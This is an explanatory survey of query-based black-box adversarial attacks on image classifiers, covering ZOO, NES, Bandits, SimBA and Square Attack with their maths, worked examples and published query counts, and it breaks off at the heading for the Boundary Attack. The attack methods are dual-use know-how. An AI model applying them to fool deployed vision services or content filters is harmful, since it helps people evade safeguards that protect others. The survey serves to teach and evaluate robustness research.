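# Query-based black-box attacks on image classifiers, and the limits that victims place on queries

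## The setting: attacking a classifier through its answers

In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker tries to make an image classifier err by sending it many slightly altered copies of one picture, using the results to choose each new alteration. The classifier is called a "black box" because it runs on someone else's computer and the attacker can see only its input and output. Companies sell image classification in this form, through an interface (an API) that accepts a picture and returns labels. Researchers developed the attacks on photographs and later adapted them to point clouds, which are unordered sets of 3D coordinates sampled from the surface of an object or scene.

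### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function f that maps such a list x to a score for each possible class. The scores are often probabilities, such as 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog", and 0.10 spread over the other classes. The predicted class, or top label, is the class with the highest score.

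An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, print a photograph of a stop sign beside a copy that looks the same to a person and that a neural network classifies as a yield sign. Write y for the correct class and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the d numbers in the picture. The attacker's problem is then:

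find δ such that argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]ᵈ

The argmax is the class with the highest score, so the first condition holds only when the classifier is wrong. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker allows. The last condition keeps x + δ a valid image. This problem is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class t and replaces the first condition with argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) = t. Every solution to the targeted problem also solves the untargeted one, so the targeted problem is at least as hard.

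The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change δ. The two common choices are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one number. For a toy picture of four numbers, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. If all four numbers change by 0.04 instead, the L-infinity norm stays at 0.04 while the L2 norm rises to 0.08.

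In full-size images, the L-infinity and L2 norms allow very different changes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which presents an attack that uses the classifier's scores, sets budgets of 0.05 for L-infinity and 5 for L2. The L-infinity budget lets the attacker change all 150,528 numbers in an image by 0.05, or about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels, and the L2 norm of that change is about 19. The L2 budget lets the attacker change 25 numbers from 0 to 1 if the rest stay the same. A success rate measured under one norm therefore does not carry over to the other.

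Both norms approximate what a person would overlook, and the formula assumes that a small change does not alter the image's true class. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and note that the evaluations they reviewed share this assumption and start from images that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is therefore the share of correctly classified images for which the attack succeeds within its budgets.

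### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access has the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the white-box case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as when an attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters. Full access makes the problem easy because the attacker can compute gradients. The attacker can track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. In the cat picture the margin is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and once it drops below zero the predicted class has changed. Because a neural network is a chain of simple functions, the attacker can apply the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers and get the derivative of the margin with respect to every input number in a single pass. This list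 of derivatives is the gradient, and it shows which way to nudge each number so that the margin falls fastest. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, put the success rate of white-box attacks at almost 100% within a few steps.

The backward pass needs the parameters of every layer, so an attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the gradient from queries. A query is one input sent to the victim, together with the answer it returns. To estimate the slope for one input number, the attacker raises it by a small amount h and queries, lowers it by h from its original value and queries again, then divides the difference in the margin by 2h. Doing this for every number in the picture takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries for a single step. Much of the research on score-based attacks looks for ways to find a useful direction with a small fraction of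 these queries. Some methods don't use the gradient at all and instead keep random changes that lower the margin.

An attacker who sees only the top label can't make this measurement. If the classifier is confident that a picture shows a cat, it returns "cat" both before and after a small change, so the difference is zero. The label changes only when the picture crosses the decision boundary, the surface in input space that separates one predicted class from another. Label-only attacks (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based") therefore start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and shrink its distance from the original, whereas score-based attacks start from the original and search within the budget ε for an error. *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of published methods by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), sets out this difference.

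Real services do not always fit one of these levels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) described three services then running. Clarifai's nudity filter returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores that did not sum to one, and only for a few top classes. Google Photos attached labels without scores.

An attack that sees more of a classifier's output should be stronger, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives the greater strength of score-based attacks as a reason for concentrating on them. Published attacks do not always follow this ranking. Suya and colleagues adapted existing attacks to the case where only the top few scores are visible. The adapted attacks beat earlier ones for that case but did worse than attacks that use only labels, probably because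 little work has gone into this case.

### Borrowing a model or querying the victim

An attacker who cannot get the victim's gradients can instead use those of a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker owns and has full access to. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and sends it to the victim. The example can fool the victim too because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

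Transfer attacks need few or no queries, but the attacker must find or train a surrogate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says this takes a lot of computation when the victim was trained on a collection as large as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Transfer attacks also fail more often, especially when targeted. Query attacks need no surrogate or training data, but they take time, incur fees, and send the victim a stream of nearly identical pictures that it may notice. Many methods combine the two, for instance by using a surrogate to pick a promising starting point for the queries.

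Attacks on classifiers are older than either route. NIST traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups with full access to their target models independently used gradients to fool neural networks.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need access to a classifier's internals. They uploaded a set of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers, and received a network they could query but not inspect. Acting as the attacker, they started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. They queried the victim for labels, trained a surrogate on them, and used the surrogate's gradients to make a new image from each old one, shifted in a direction that changed the surrogate's output. They then queried the victim for labels on the new images and repeated the cycle. The set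 doubled each round and reached 6,400 images after six rounds.

The surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images that the researchers computed on the surrogate. The rate rose to 84.24% when they started the surrogate's training from 150 digits out of the standard test set. With 800 queries, the rates over 10,000 adversarial images were 96.19% for Amazon's hosted model and 88.94% for Google's. Once a surrogate is trained, an attacker can compute more adversarial images without further queries. NIST mistakenly lists this surrogate training under score-based queries, because the researchers used only the top label, even though Amazon's service also returned probabilities.

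These victims were easy to attack by later standards. The images were small, there were ten classes, and the perturbation budget was 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, six times the budget later used for photographs in *Square Attack*. A related paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), showed that the surrogate and victim need not be the same kind of model, except when the victim is a decision tree.

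According to Ilyas and colleagues, two groups found in 2017 that adversarial examples made for a surrogate often failed against the victim when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class. Both groups instead estimated the gradient from the victim's own output, one input number at a time. Chen and colleagues, one of the two groups, called their method ZOO, for zeroth-order optimization, which uses function values and no derivatives. A targeted attack of this kind on an ImageNet classifier took on the order of a million queries or more. Label-only attacks appeared at about the same time. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues now implements 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks.

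### The classifier as an oracle

Papernot and colleagues call the victim an oracle, and *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that the field borrowed this way of modelling the attacker from cryptography. In cryptography, an oracle is any system that reveals a small fact about its secrets in response to an input the attacker chooses.

The standard case is the padding oracle. Some encryption schemes pad the last block of a message, and some servers returned a distinct error when the padding of a decrypted message was malformed. That error is a yes-or-no answer about the hidden text. An attacker who intercepts a message can try up to 256 values for one of its bytes until the error disappears, then work out one byte of the plaintext from the value that succeeded. Recovering a 16-byte block takes at most about 4,096 queries, whereas guessing a 128-bit key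 could take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

A classifier that returns only its top label leaks information in the same way. If the attacker gradually blends the cat picture into any picture that the classifier labels "dog", the label flips somewhere along the way. To find where, the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the flip, and repeats. Ten queries locate the decision boundary to within 1/1,024 of the distance between the two pictures, even though each query reveals only whether the label is "cat".

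The comparison fails in two ways. First, a padding attack ends when the attacker has the plaintext, but an ordinary query attack on a classifier has to start again with the next picture because there is no secret whose recovery would end the attack. Training a surrogate is closer to stealing a key. Second, a server can return the same error for every malformed message without losing anything of value, but a classifier can't make its answers equally uninformative because customers pay for them.

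### How papers report results

An attack has a query budget as well as a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the task as starting from a correctly classified image and finding an adversarial example within distance ε using no more than n queries. It counts the attempt as a failure if the queries run out. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) judges attacks on success rate, number of queries and perturbation size. A success rate means little unless the other two are fixed, which is why *Back in Black* (2021) argues against comparing rates across papers that set different constraints.

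Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier at an L-infinity budget of 0.05. When they could see all scores and make up to one million queries, they reported a success rate of 99.2% and a median of 11,550 queries.

For untargeted attacks on ImageNet the customary budget is 10,000 queries per image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues, who follow that custom, compute their query statistics over successful runs only. This habit can reverse a comparison. Suppose two attacks try the same 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries each (the figures are invented):

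| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy images | 300 queries each | 200 queries each |
| 55 harder images | fails | 3,000 queries each |
| 5 hardest images | fails | fails |
| Success rate | 40% | 95% |
| Median, successes only | 300 | 3,000 |
| Mean, successes only | 300 | 1,821 |
| Median, failures entered as 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean, failures entered as 10,000 | 6,120 | 2,230 |

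Attack B needs fewer queries than Attack A on every image that either attack can break. But its median query count over successful attacks is ten times higher, because it also breaks harder images on which Attack A fails.

Something similar happened in the *Square Attack* experiments. Under the L2 norm, against the Inception v3 network, a rival attack failed on 35.5% of images and averaged 651 queries over its successes, while Square Attack failed on 7.1% and averaged 1,100. On the images that all the compared attacks had broken, the rival averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352. Square Attack had the lower median even before this restriction, so only the mean was misleading. Hard images raise the mean, and Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary took more queries across a range of attacks.

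One fix is to count each failed run as if it had used every query the cap allows, as *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does in its supplement. The median is then 10,000 whenever fewer than half the runs succeed. But both the median and the mean then depend on the cap. With a cap of 50,000 and the same failures, Attack A's mean would rise from 6,120 to 30,120.

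Li and colleagues report averages both ways and add a curve of the success rate against the number of queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) also plots the mean number of queries at each level of success. Curves are most useful to readers with a particular query limit in mind. If a service cut off each user after 250 queries, Attack A would break none of the 100 images and Attack B would break 40. With a limit of 500, both would break the same number.

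## Attacks that use the classifier's scores

Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient from many small measurements and then shift the whole image along it. Others try one change at a time and keep it if the scores improve. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, sorts the attacks into the same two groups.

The attacker tries to lower a single number called the loss, written F(x) for a picture x. In an untargeted attack, F can be the margin or the probability of the correct class. In a targeted attack, it can be the negative of the target class's probability.

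### Measuring the slope one number at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built their attack on the two-sided measurement described earlier, called the symmetric finite difference. For the i-th number in the picture, the estimated slope is:

ĝᵢ = [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small constant, 0.0001 in their experiments. Measuring on both sides makes the estimate more accurate. By Taylor's theorem,

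F(x ± h·eᵢ) = F(x) ± h·F′ + (h²/2)·F″ ± (h³/6)·F‴ + …

where the primes mark derivatives with respect to the i-th number. Subtracting one version from the other cancels F(x) and the F″ term, and dividing by 2h leaves F′ plus an error of about (h²/6)·F‴. A one-sided difference, [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x)] / h, has an error of about (h/2)·F″, which is usually larger when h is small. But it needs only about half the queries, because a single query for F(x) serves every number in the picture. The attacker can't shrink h without limit, since the difference between two scores eventually disappears into rounding, or into any noise that the service adds.

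Inception v3, a common victim in these papers, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. One full estimate of the gradient takes 536,406 queries with symmetric differences, or 268,204 with one-sided ones. An attack that needed a hundred symmetric estimates would use more than 53 million queries.

In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 of the numbers at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those 128, instead of making a full estimate. One full estimate would take as many queries as about 2,095 such iterations. Adam, a rule common in neural network training, sets the size of each change using running averages of past slopes. The researchers also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. Computing the curvature takes only one extra query for the whole batch, to get F(x), because the attacker has already measured the other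 two values needed for each number. Adam usually ran faster and gave smaller perturbations.

The choice of loss matters because a trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. Inception v3 classified one of the test pictures as a bagel with probability 97.0% and as a grand piano with probability 0.0006%. Doubling the piano's probability would change the margin between the two probabilities by only 0.000006. Chen and colleagues therefore computed the margin from the logarithms of the probabilities, where the same doubling changes it by 0.69. They also added the squared L2 norm of the perturbation to the loss, so the attacker looks for a small change instead of staying under a fixed budget.

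Searching over 268,203 numbers is a lot of work, even at 256 queries per iteration. For most of the ImageNet tests, the researchers searched for a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the picture. This leaves 3,072 numbers to choose, about 87 times fewer, but rules out some perturbations that would have succeeded. For hard pictures, they started with the small grid and later moved to 64 × 64 and 128 × 128. On the larger grids, they sampled more often from regions where the perturbation had already changed a lot, which tended to be near the main object.

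An untargeted attack on the small grid had failed on the bagel picture. With the growing grid and selective sampling, the researchers got Inception v3 to classify it as a grand piano after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries at 256 per iteration. Without the growing grid they had no success in 20,000 iterations, and without selective sampling they needed 17,403. A result from one picture is weak evidence of how often targeted attacks on ImageNet would succeed.

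The evidence is better for smaller images. In targeted attacks on handwritten digits, ZOO with Adam succeeded 98.9% of the time, while the better of two attacks through a surrogate model succeeded 26.74% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the rates were 96.8% and 11.48%. The surrogate's training started from only 150 images, and attacks through a better-trained one might have succeeded more often.

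### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas and colleagues changed every number in the picture at once, in random directions. They took the method, natural evolution strategies (NES), from earlier work on optimisation without derivatives. It starts by replacing the loss at x with its average over a small cloud of noisy copies of x:

F̄(x) = E[F(x + σu)]

Here u is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, σ sets the size of the cloud, and E is the average over u. If σ is small, F̄ is close to F.

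The gradient of F̄ turns out to need no derivative of F. Write θ = x + σu for a noisy copy and π(θ|x) for its probability density, so that F̄(x) is the integral of F(θ)·π(θ|x) over all θ. Only π depends on x, so differentiating with respect to x affects only π. The identity ∇π = π·∇log π turns the result back into an average:

∇F̄(x) = E[F(θ)·∇ₓ log π(θ|x)]

For normally distributed noise, log π(θ|x) is −‖θ − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore:

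∇F̄(x) = E[F(x + σu)·u] / σ

The attacker can estimate this average by sampling. They query some noisy copies, multiply each loss by the noise that produced it, average the products and divide by σ.

Used like this, the estimate is very noisy. Suppose the loss is about 0.5 at every copy and σ is 0.001, the value in the paper. Each sample then contributes roughly 500·u, which is almost all noise and averages out only over a huge number of samples. The remedy is paired sampling, also called antithetic sampling, which uses every u together with its opposite −u. With m pairs the estimate is:

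ĝ = (1/2mσ) · Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)]·uⱼ

The constant part of the loss now cancels within each pair, so each term is a symmetric finite difference along uⱼ, multiplied by uⱼ.

An example image with only two pixel values shows how this recovers a gradient. Let the true gradient be (3, −1), and suppose the attacker draws the directions (1, 2) and (1, −1). The slope along the first direction is 3·1 + (−1)·2 = 1, which contributes 1·(1, 2) = (1, 2). The slope along the second is 3·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 4, which contributes 4·(1, −1) = (4, −4). The average of the two contributions is (2.5, −1), which has the correct signs and roughly the correct sizes.

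For a real image, the attacker measures far fewer directions than the image has pixel values. Each estimate in the paper uses a population of 50 noisy copies, or 25 pairs. (The paper's pseudocode treats the population size as the number of pairs, which would double the number of queries.) With 25 random directions in 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.01, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

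One step of the attack goes as follows. The attacker draws 25 noise patterns, queries the current picture with each pattern added and subtracted, and computes ĝ from the 50 answers. They then keep only the sign of each entry of ĝ, move every number in the picture by 0.01 against that sign, and clip the result to the perturbation budget:

x ← clip(x − 0.01·sign(ĝ), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

where x₀ is the original picture. Suppose a red value was 0.400 in the original and stands at 0.445 now. With a budget of 0.05 it must stay between 0.350 and 0.450. If its estimated slope is negative, the step would raise it to 0.455, and clipping brings it back to 0.450. The attacker repeats this until the classifier returns the target class. Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, which blends each new estimate with earlier ones.

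Such a poor estimate of the gradient is good enough because a weak bias in the right direction adds up over hundreds of thousands of numbers. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs. They gave a random 20% of the numbers in each picture the correct sign of the gradient and the rest random signs, then moved every number by 0.05 in the direction of its sign. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so around 60% of all the signs were correct. This single step made the classifier err on more than 60% of the pictures.

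NES also works when the service returns only the top class and its probability. The attacker starts with a photograph of the target class, because the service wouldn't return the target's probability for the original picture. The photograph is clipped so that no pixel value differs from the original's by more than 0.5. The attacker then alternates between raising the target's probability with NES and tightening the limit, as long as the target stays on top. Ilyas and colleagues reached the usual limit of 0.05 this way on 93.6% of the pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times the median with full scores. They also used this method in a test on a commercial service.

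### Using what the attacker already knows

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step, and *Prior Convictions* argues that attacks that do this have little room to improve on NES. Each measured slope gives one linear equation for the gradient. There are too few equations to determine it, and the standard solution is least squares, which picks the shortest gradient that fits them all. The paper proves that NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, and that least squares is optimal when nothing else is known about the gradient.

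The proof is weak at realistic sizes. For 100 queries on an image of 300,000 numbers, the paper's bound on the difference between the two methods is 1.25‖g‖², where g is the true gradient. This bound is uninformative because the difference can never exceed ‖g‖². The conclusion is still plausible, because 100 random directions in so large a space are almost at right angles to each other, which makes the two methods nearly agree.

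More useful is the observation that the gradient is not completely unknown. Ilyas and colleagues measured two regularities, which they call priors:

- Consecutive gradients are similar. Along the path of an NES attack, the cosine between the true gradient at one step and at the next was typically about 0.9.
- Neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. When the researchers replaced the gradient in each square tile of pixels with the tile's average, the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original.

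To use the similarity between gradients at successive steps, the attacker keeps a running guess v of the gradient and corrects it at every step. They draw a random direction u and form two guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant. They then move the picture a short distance along each guess and query the classifier on both results. If the loss is higher for v + δu, that guess matches the gradient better, so the attacker shifts v towards u. Otherwise they shift it away from u. The size of the shift grows with the difference between the two losses. The attacker then moves the picture against v and repeats the process. Each round takes two queries, whereas the NES attack that the paper uses for comparison takes 100 per step under the L-infinity norm and 10 under L2.

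The attacker uses the similarity between neighbours by storing one value of v per colour for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduces the number of values to learn from 268,203 to about 7,500. The name "bandits" comes from the theory of repeated decisions, in which a player learns only the result of the action they chose, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines.

The researchers ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception v3, with a cap of 10,000 queries:

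| Attack | Failure rate, L-infinity | Mean queries, L-infinity | Failure rate, L2 | Mean queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, similarity over time only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, both similarities | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

The means include only successful attacks, so they understate the gain. On the pictures that NES also attacked successfully, bandits with both similarities averaged 703 queries under L-infinity and 999 under L2. These are savings of about 2.5-fold and 2.9-fold, although the paper's text gives a fivefold saving for L2. Against another network, VGG16, however, bandits failed more often than NES under L2, on 17.2% of the pictures compared with 11.6%. The researchers had tuned their settings on Inception v3 and did not adjust them for other networks.

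### SimBA: keeping the steps that help

An attacker can also act on each measurement at once instead of collecting many into an estimate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* presents a method of this kind called SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It works as follows:

1. Query the original picture and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Pick a random direction that has not come up before. In the simplest version, this is one colour value of one pixel.
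3. Add a fixed step in that direction and query. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
4. If it does not fall, subtract the step instead and query again. Keep that change if the probability falls, and otherwise drop the direction.
5. Stop when the top label changes, or go back to step 2.

The toy attack below uses the earlier cat picture, which the classifier scores at 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog". The step is 0.2, as in the paper, and the scores are invented. We assume that every value can move by 0.2 in either direction.

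| Direction | "Cat" after adding 0.2 | "Cat" after subtracting 0.2 | Result | Best "cat" score so far | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original picture) | – | – | – | 0.70 | 1 |
| Green value of pixel A | 0.66 | not tried | keep + | 0.66 | 2 |
| Red value of pixel B | 0.69 | 0.58 | keep − | 0.58 | 4 |
| Blue value of pixel C | 0.60 | 0.59 | drop | 0.58 | 6 |
| Red value of pixel D | 0.41 | not tried | keep +; "dog" is now 0.45 | 0.41 | 7 |

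Adding 0.2 to pixel B gives a score of 0.69. This is lower than the original 0.70 but higher than the current best of 0.66, so the attacker rejects the change. The attack ends after seven queries because "dog" now scores higher than "cat". Three values have changed by 0.2 each, so the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35. A real attack usually needs hundreds of queries.

The directions are perpendicular to each other and never repeat, so no step can cancel an earlier one. For the same reason, the total change after T kept steps of size 0.2 has an L2 norm of 0.2·√T, so an L2 budget of 5 allows 625 kept steps. Halving the step size would allow four times as many.

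SimBA works because either adding or subtracting a random direction usually lowers the probability of the correct class. In tests on ResNet-50, another common victim network, this was true of 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of directions that were broad, smooth wave patterns across the whole picture. These waves come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. The variant of SimBA that uses the low-frequency waves is called SimBA-DCT.

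On ImageNet, SimBA-DCT's waves lowered the median number of queries from the pixel version's 944 to 582 in untargeted attacks, and from 7,038 to 4,854 in targeted ones. But in targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT still failed on about 2.5% of the pictures after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. The waves gave no advantage on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, where targeted attacks averaged 353 queries with them and 322 without.

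SimBA can also work against a service that returns only some of its scores. Against Google Cloud Vision, the attack lowered the highest score among each picture's original top three labels. It removed all three labels from about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries per picture.

### Square Attack: overwriting random patches

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that each of SimBA's small steps uses only a little of the perturbation budget, and that the attacker can't reverse a step that later turns out to be unhelpful. Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker can take larger steps. Successful perturbations usually push almost every number to the limit, either up or down by ε, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each number. SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, uses this idea with a fixed grid of blocks that it gradually refines.

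Square Attack chooses the signs in squares at random positions. The attacker starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe is shifted up or down by the full ε in each colour, at random. From then on, every iteration takes one query:

1. Pick a random position for a square of the current size.
2. For each of the three colours, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
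3. Query the new picture. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the square, and otherwise restore what was there before.

With a budget of 0.05, for example, a red value of 0.40 in the original becomes 0.35 or 0.45. A later square can cover part of an earlier one and reverse the signs of its changes, so the attacker can correct mistakes while every value still differs from the original by the full budget.

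The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes large changes early and fine adjustments later. They start at 5% of the picture's area, or 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, and the last squares measure about 3 × 3 pixels.

In the L2 version, all the pixels share one budget, so the attacker has to reduce the perturbation elsewhere to strengthen it in one square. They pick two squares at random, erase the perturbation in one and use the freed budget in the other.

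Squares suit attacks on convolutional networks because of how the first layer processes an image. It slides small filters across the image, each covering a patch of, say, 3 × 3 pixels, and outputs a weighted sum of the values in each patch. Changing one pixel in a patch affects only one term of its sum, so an attacker needs to change the whole patch to have a chance of the largest possible effect. If the attacker can change 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 patches, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10, and a 2 × 18 strip none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that for any given area, a square or the shape closest to one contains the most complete patches.

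This argument covers only the first layer, and only the largest change that is possible there. The actual change depends on the filter's weights, which the attacker doesn't know. The researchers therefore also tested each part of the design separately, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05:

| Shape of each change | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
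|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per pixel and colour | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per pixel and colour | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version fooled the classifier on every image. Most of the reduction in queries came from grouping the pixels and giving each group a single sign per colour. Using squares instead of rectangles only reduced the mean from 93 queries to 73. The paper also proves that random search of this kind eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. But the proof applies to the version with a separate sign for every pixel and colour, and it doesn't guarantee that the point is an adversarial example.

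Square Attack can succeed even where white-box attacks do poorly. Some defences make a classifier's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. One test attacked a handwritten-digit network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, using an L2 budget of 2.5. After a standard white-box attack with 100 random restarts, the network classified 36.0% of the digits correctly. After a single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries, it classified only 2.4% correctly, compared with 32.4% after Bandits and 75.8% after SimBA. SimBA does not estimate a gradient either, so avoiding gradient estimates can't fully explain Square Attack's success. SimBA's small steps probably depend on the local slope almost as much as a gradient estimate does, whereas Square Attack makes large jumps.

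### Published query counts

The main results from the original papers, all on ImageNet, are as follows:

| Method | Victim | Goal | Perturbation | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Inception v3 | untargeted | L2, no fixed budget, mean 1.20 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES (2018) | Inception v3 | targeted | L-infinity, budget 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Bandits (2018) | Inception v3 | untargeted | L-infinity, budget not given with the results | 95.4% | mean 1,117 |
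| SimBA (2019) | ResNet-50 | untargeted | L2, no fixed budget, mean 3.98 | 98.6% | mean 1,665 |
| SimBA-DCT (2019) | ResNet-50 | untargeted | L2, no fixed budget, mean 3.06 | 97.8% | mean 1,283 |
| Square Attack (2019) | Inception v3 | untargeted | L-infinity, budget 0.05 | 99.7% | mean 197 |
| Square Attack (2019) | ResNet-50 | untargeted | L-infinity, budget 0.05 | 100% | mean 73 |
| Square Attack (2019) | ResNet-50 | untargeted | L2, budget 5 | 99.3% | mean 616 |

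Chen and colleagues give no query total for ZOO, so the figure of 384,000 assumes two queries for each of the 192,000 slopes they measured per picture. ZOO produced much smaller perturbations than the later methods, although a white-box attack on the same network succeeded every time with a mean L2 norm of only 0.37.

The table shows a large drop in queries between 2017 and 2019, but it isn't a fair ranking of the methods because their goals, norms and budgets differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running several methods on the same pictures with the same budgets. Under L-infinity with a budget of 0.05, bandits averaged 957 queries against Inception v3 and 727 against ResNet-50, about five and ten times as many as Square Attack. Square Attack's median against VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled that network on at least half of the pictures where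 the attack succeeded. The researchers were comparing their own attack with its rivals, though they mostly used the rivals' code and suggested settings.

Their experiments also show how much SimBA's success rate depends on having no fixed budget. With an L2 budget of 5, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the pictures against ResNet-50, compared with 2.2% in its own paper. Its reported lead over bandits is also doubtful. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports a mean of 5,251 queries and a success rate of 80.5% for bandits against ResNet-50. For the same norm and type of network, Ilyas and colleagues had reported 993 queries and 90.3%, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later measured 939 queries and 93.2%. In that later comparison, SimBA-DCT had a lower mean than bandits (582 queries versus 939) but a higher median (467 versus 392), and it failed almost twice as often.

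Researchers still use these methods. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes two methods as common in score-based attacks, the random-direction estimator and the rule of keeping random changes that help. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls SimBA a strong baseline.

Some newer attacks search among the pictures that an image generator can produce instead of changing pixels directly. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and makes 360 or 720 queries per image. Older estimators may not work in this setting. In a toy experiment with artificial data and a small network as the victim, NES with eight queries per step succeeded in only 10% of runs, because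 each noise-removal step pulled the sample back towards its original class. A method that the paper calls ATG succeeded in every run, but results on artificial data are weak evidence of success rates on photographs.

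## Attacks that use only the predicted label

### Where a label carries information

Estimators such as ZOO and NES fail when the attacker sees only the top label, because a small change to a picture rarely changes that label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that a loss computed from the label alone is a step function, flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps.

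At the decision boundary, a small random change has about an even chance of changing the label, so each answer carries close to one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. If only one change in a hundred alters the label, an answer carries 0.08 bits on average, and if no change does, it carries none. The attacker must therefore search within a narrow region around the boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason label-only attacks are hard.

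Ilyas and colleagues used many label queries to estimate a substitute for the missing score. Most later attacks work at the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The attacker starts with a misclassified picture, so many papers report the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries instead of a success rate.

### The Boundary Attack: a random walk

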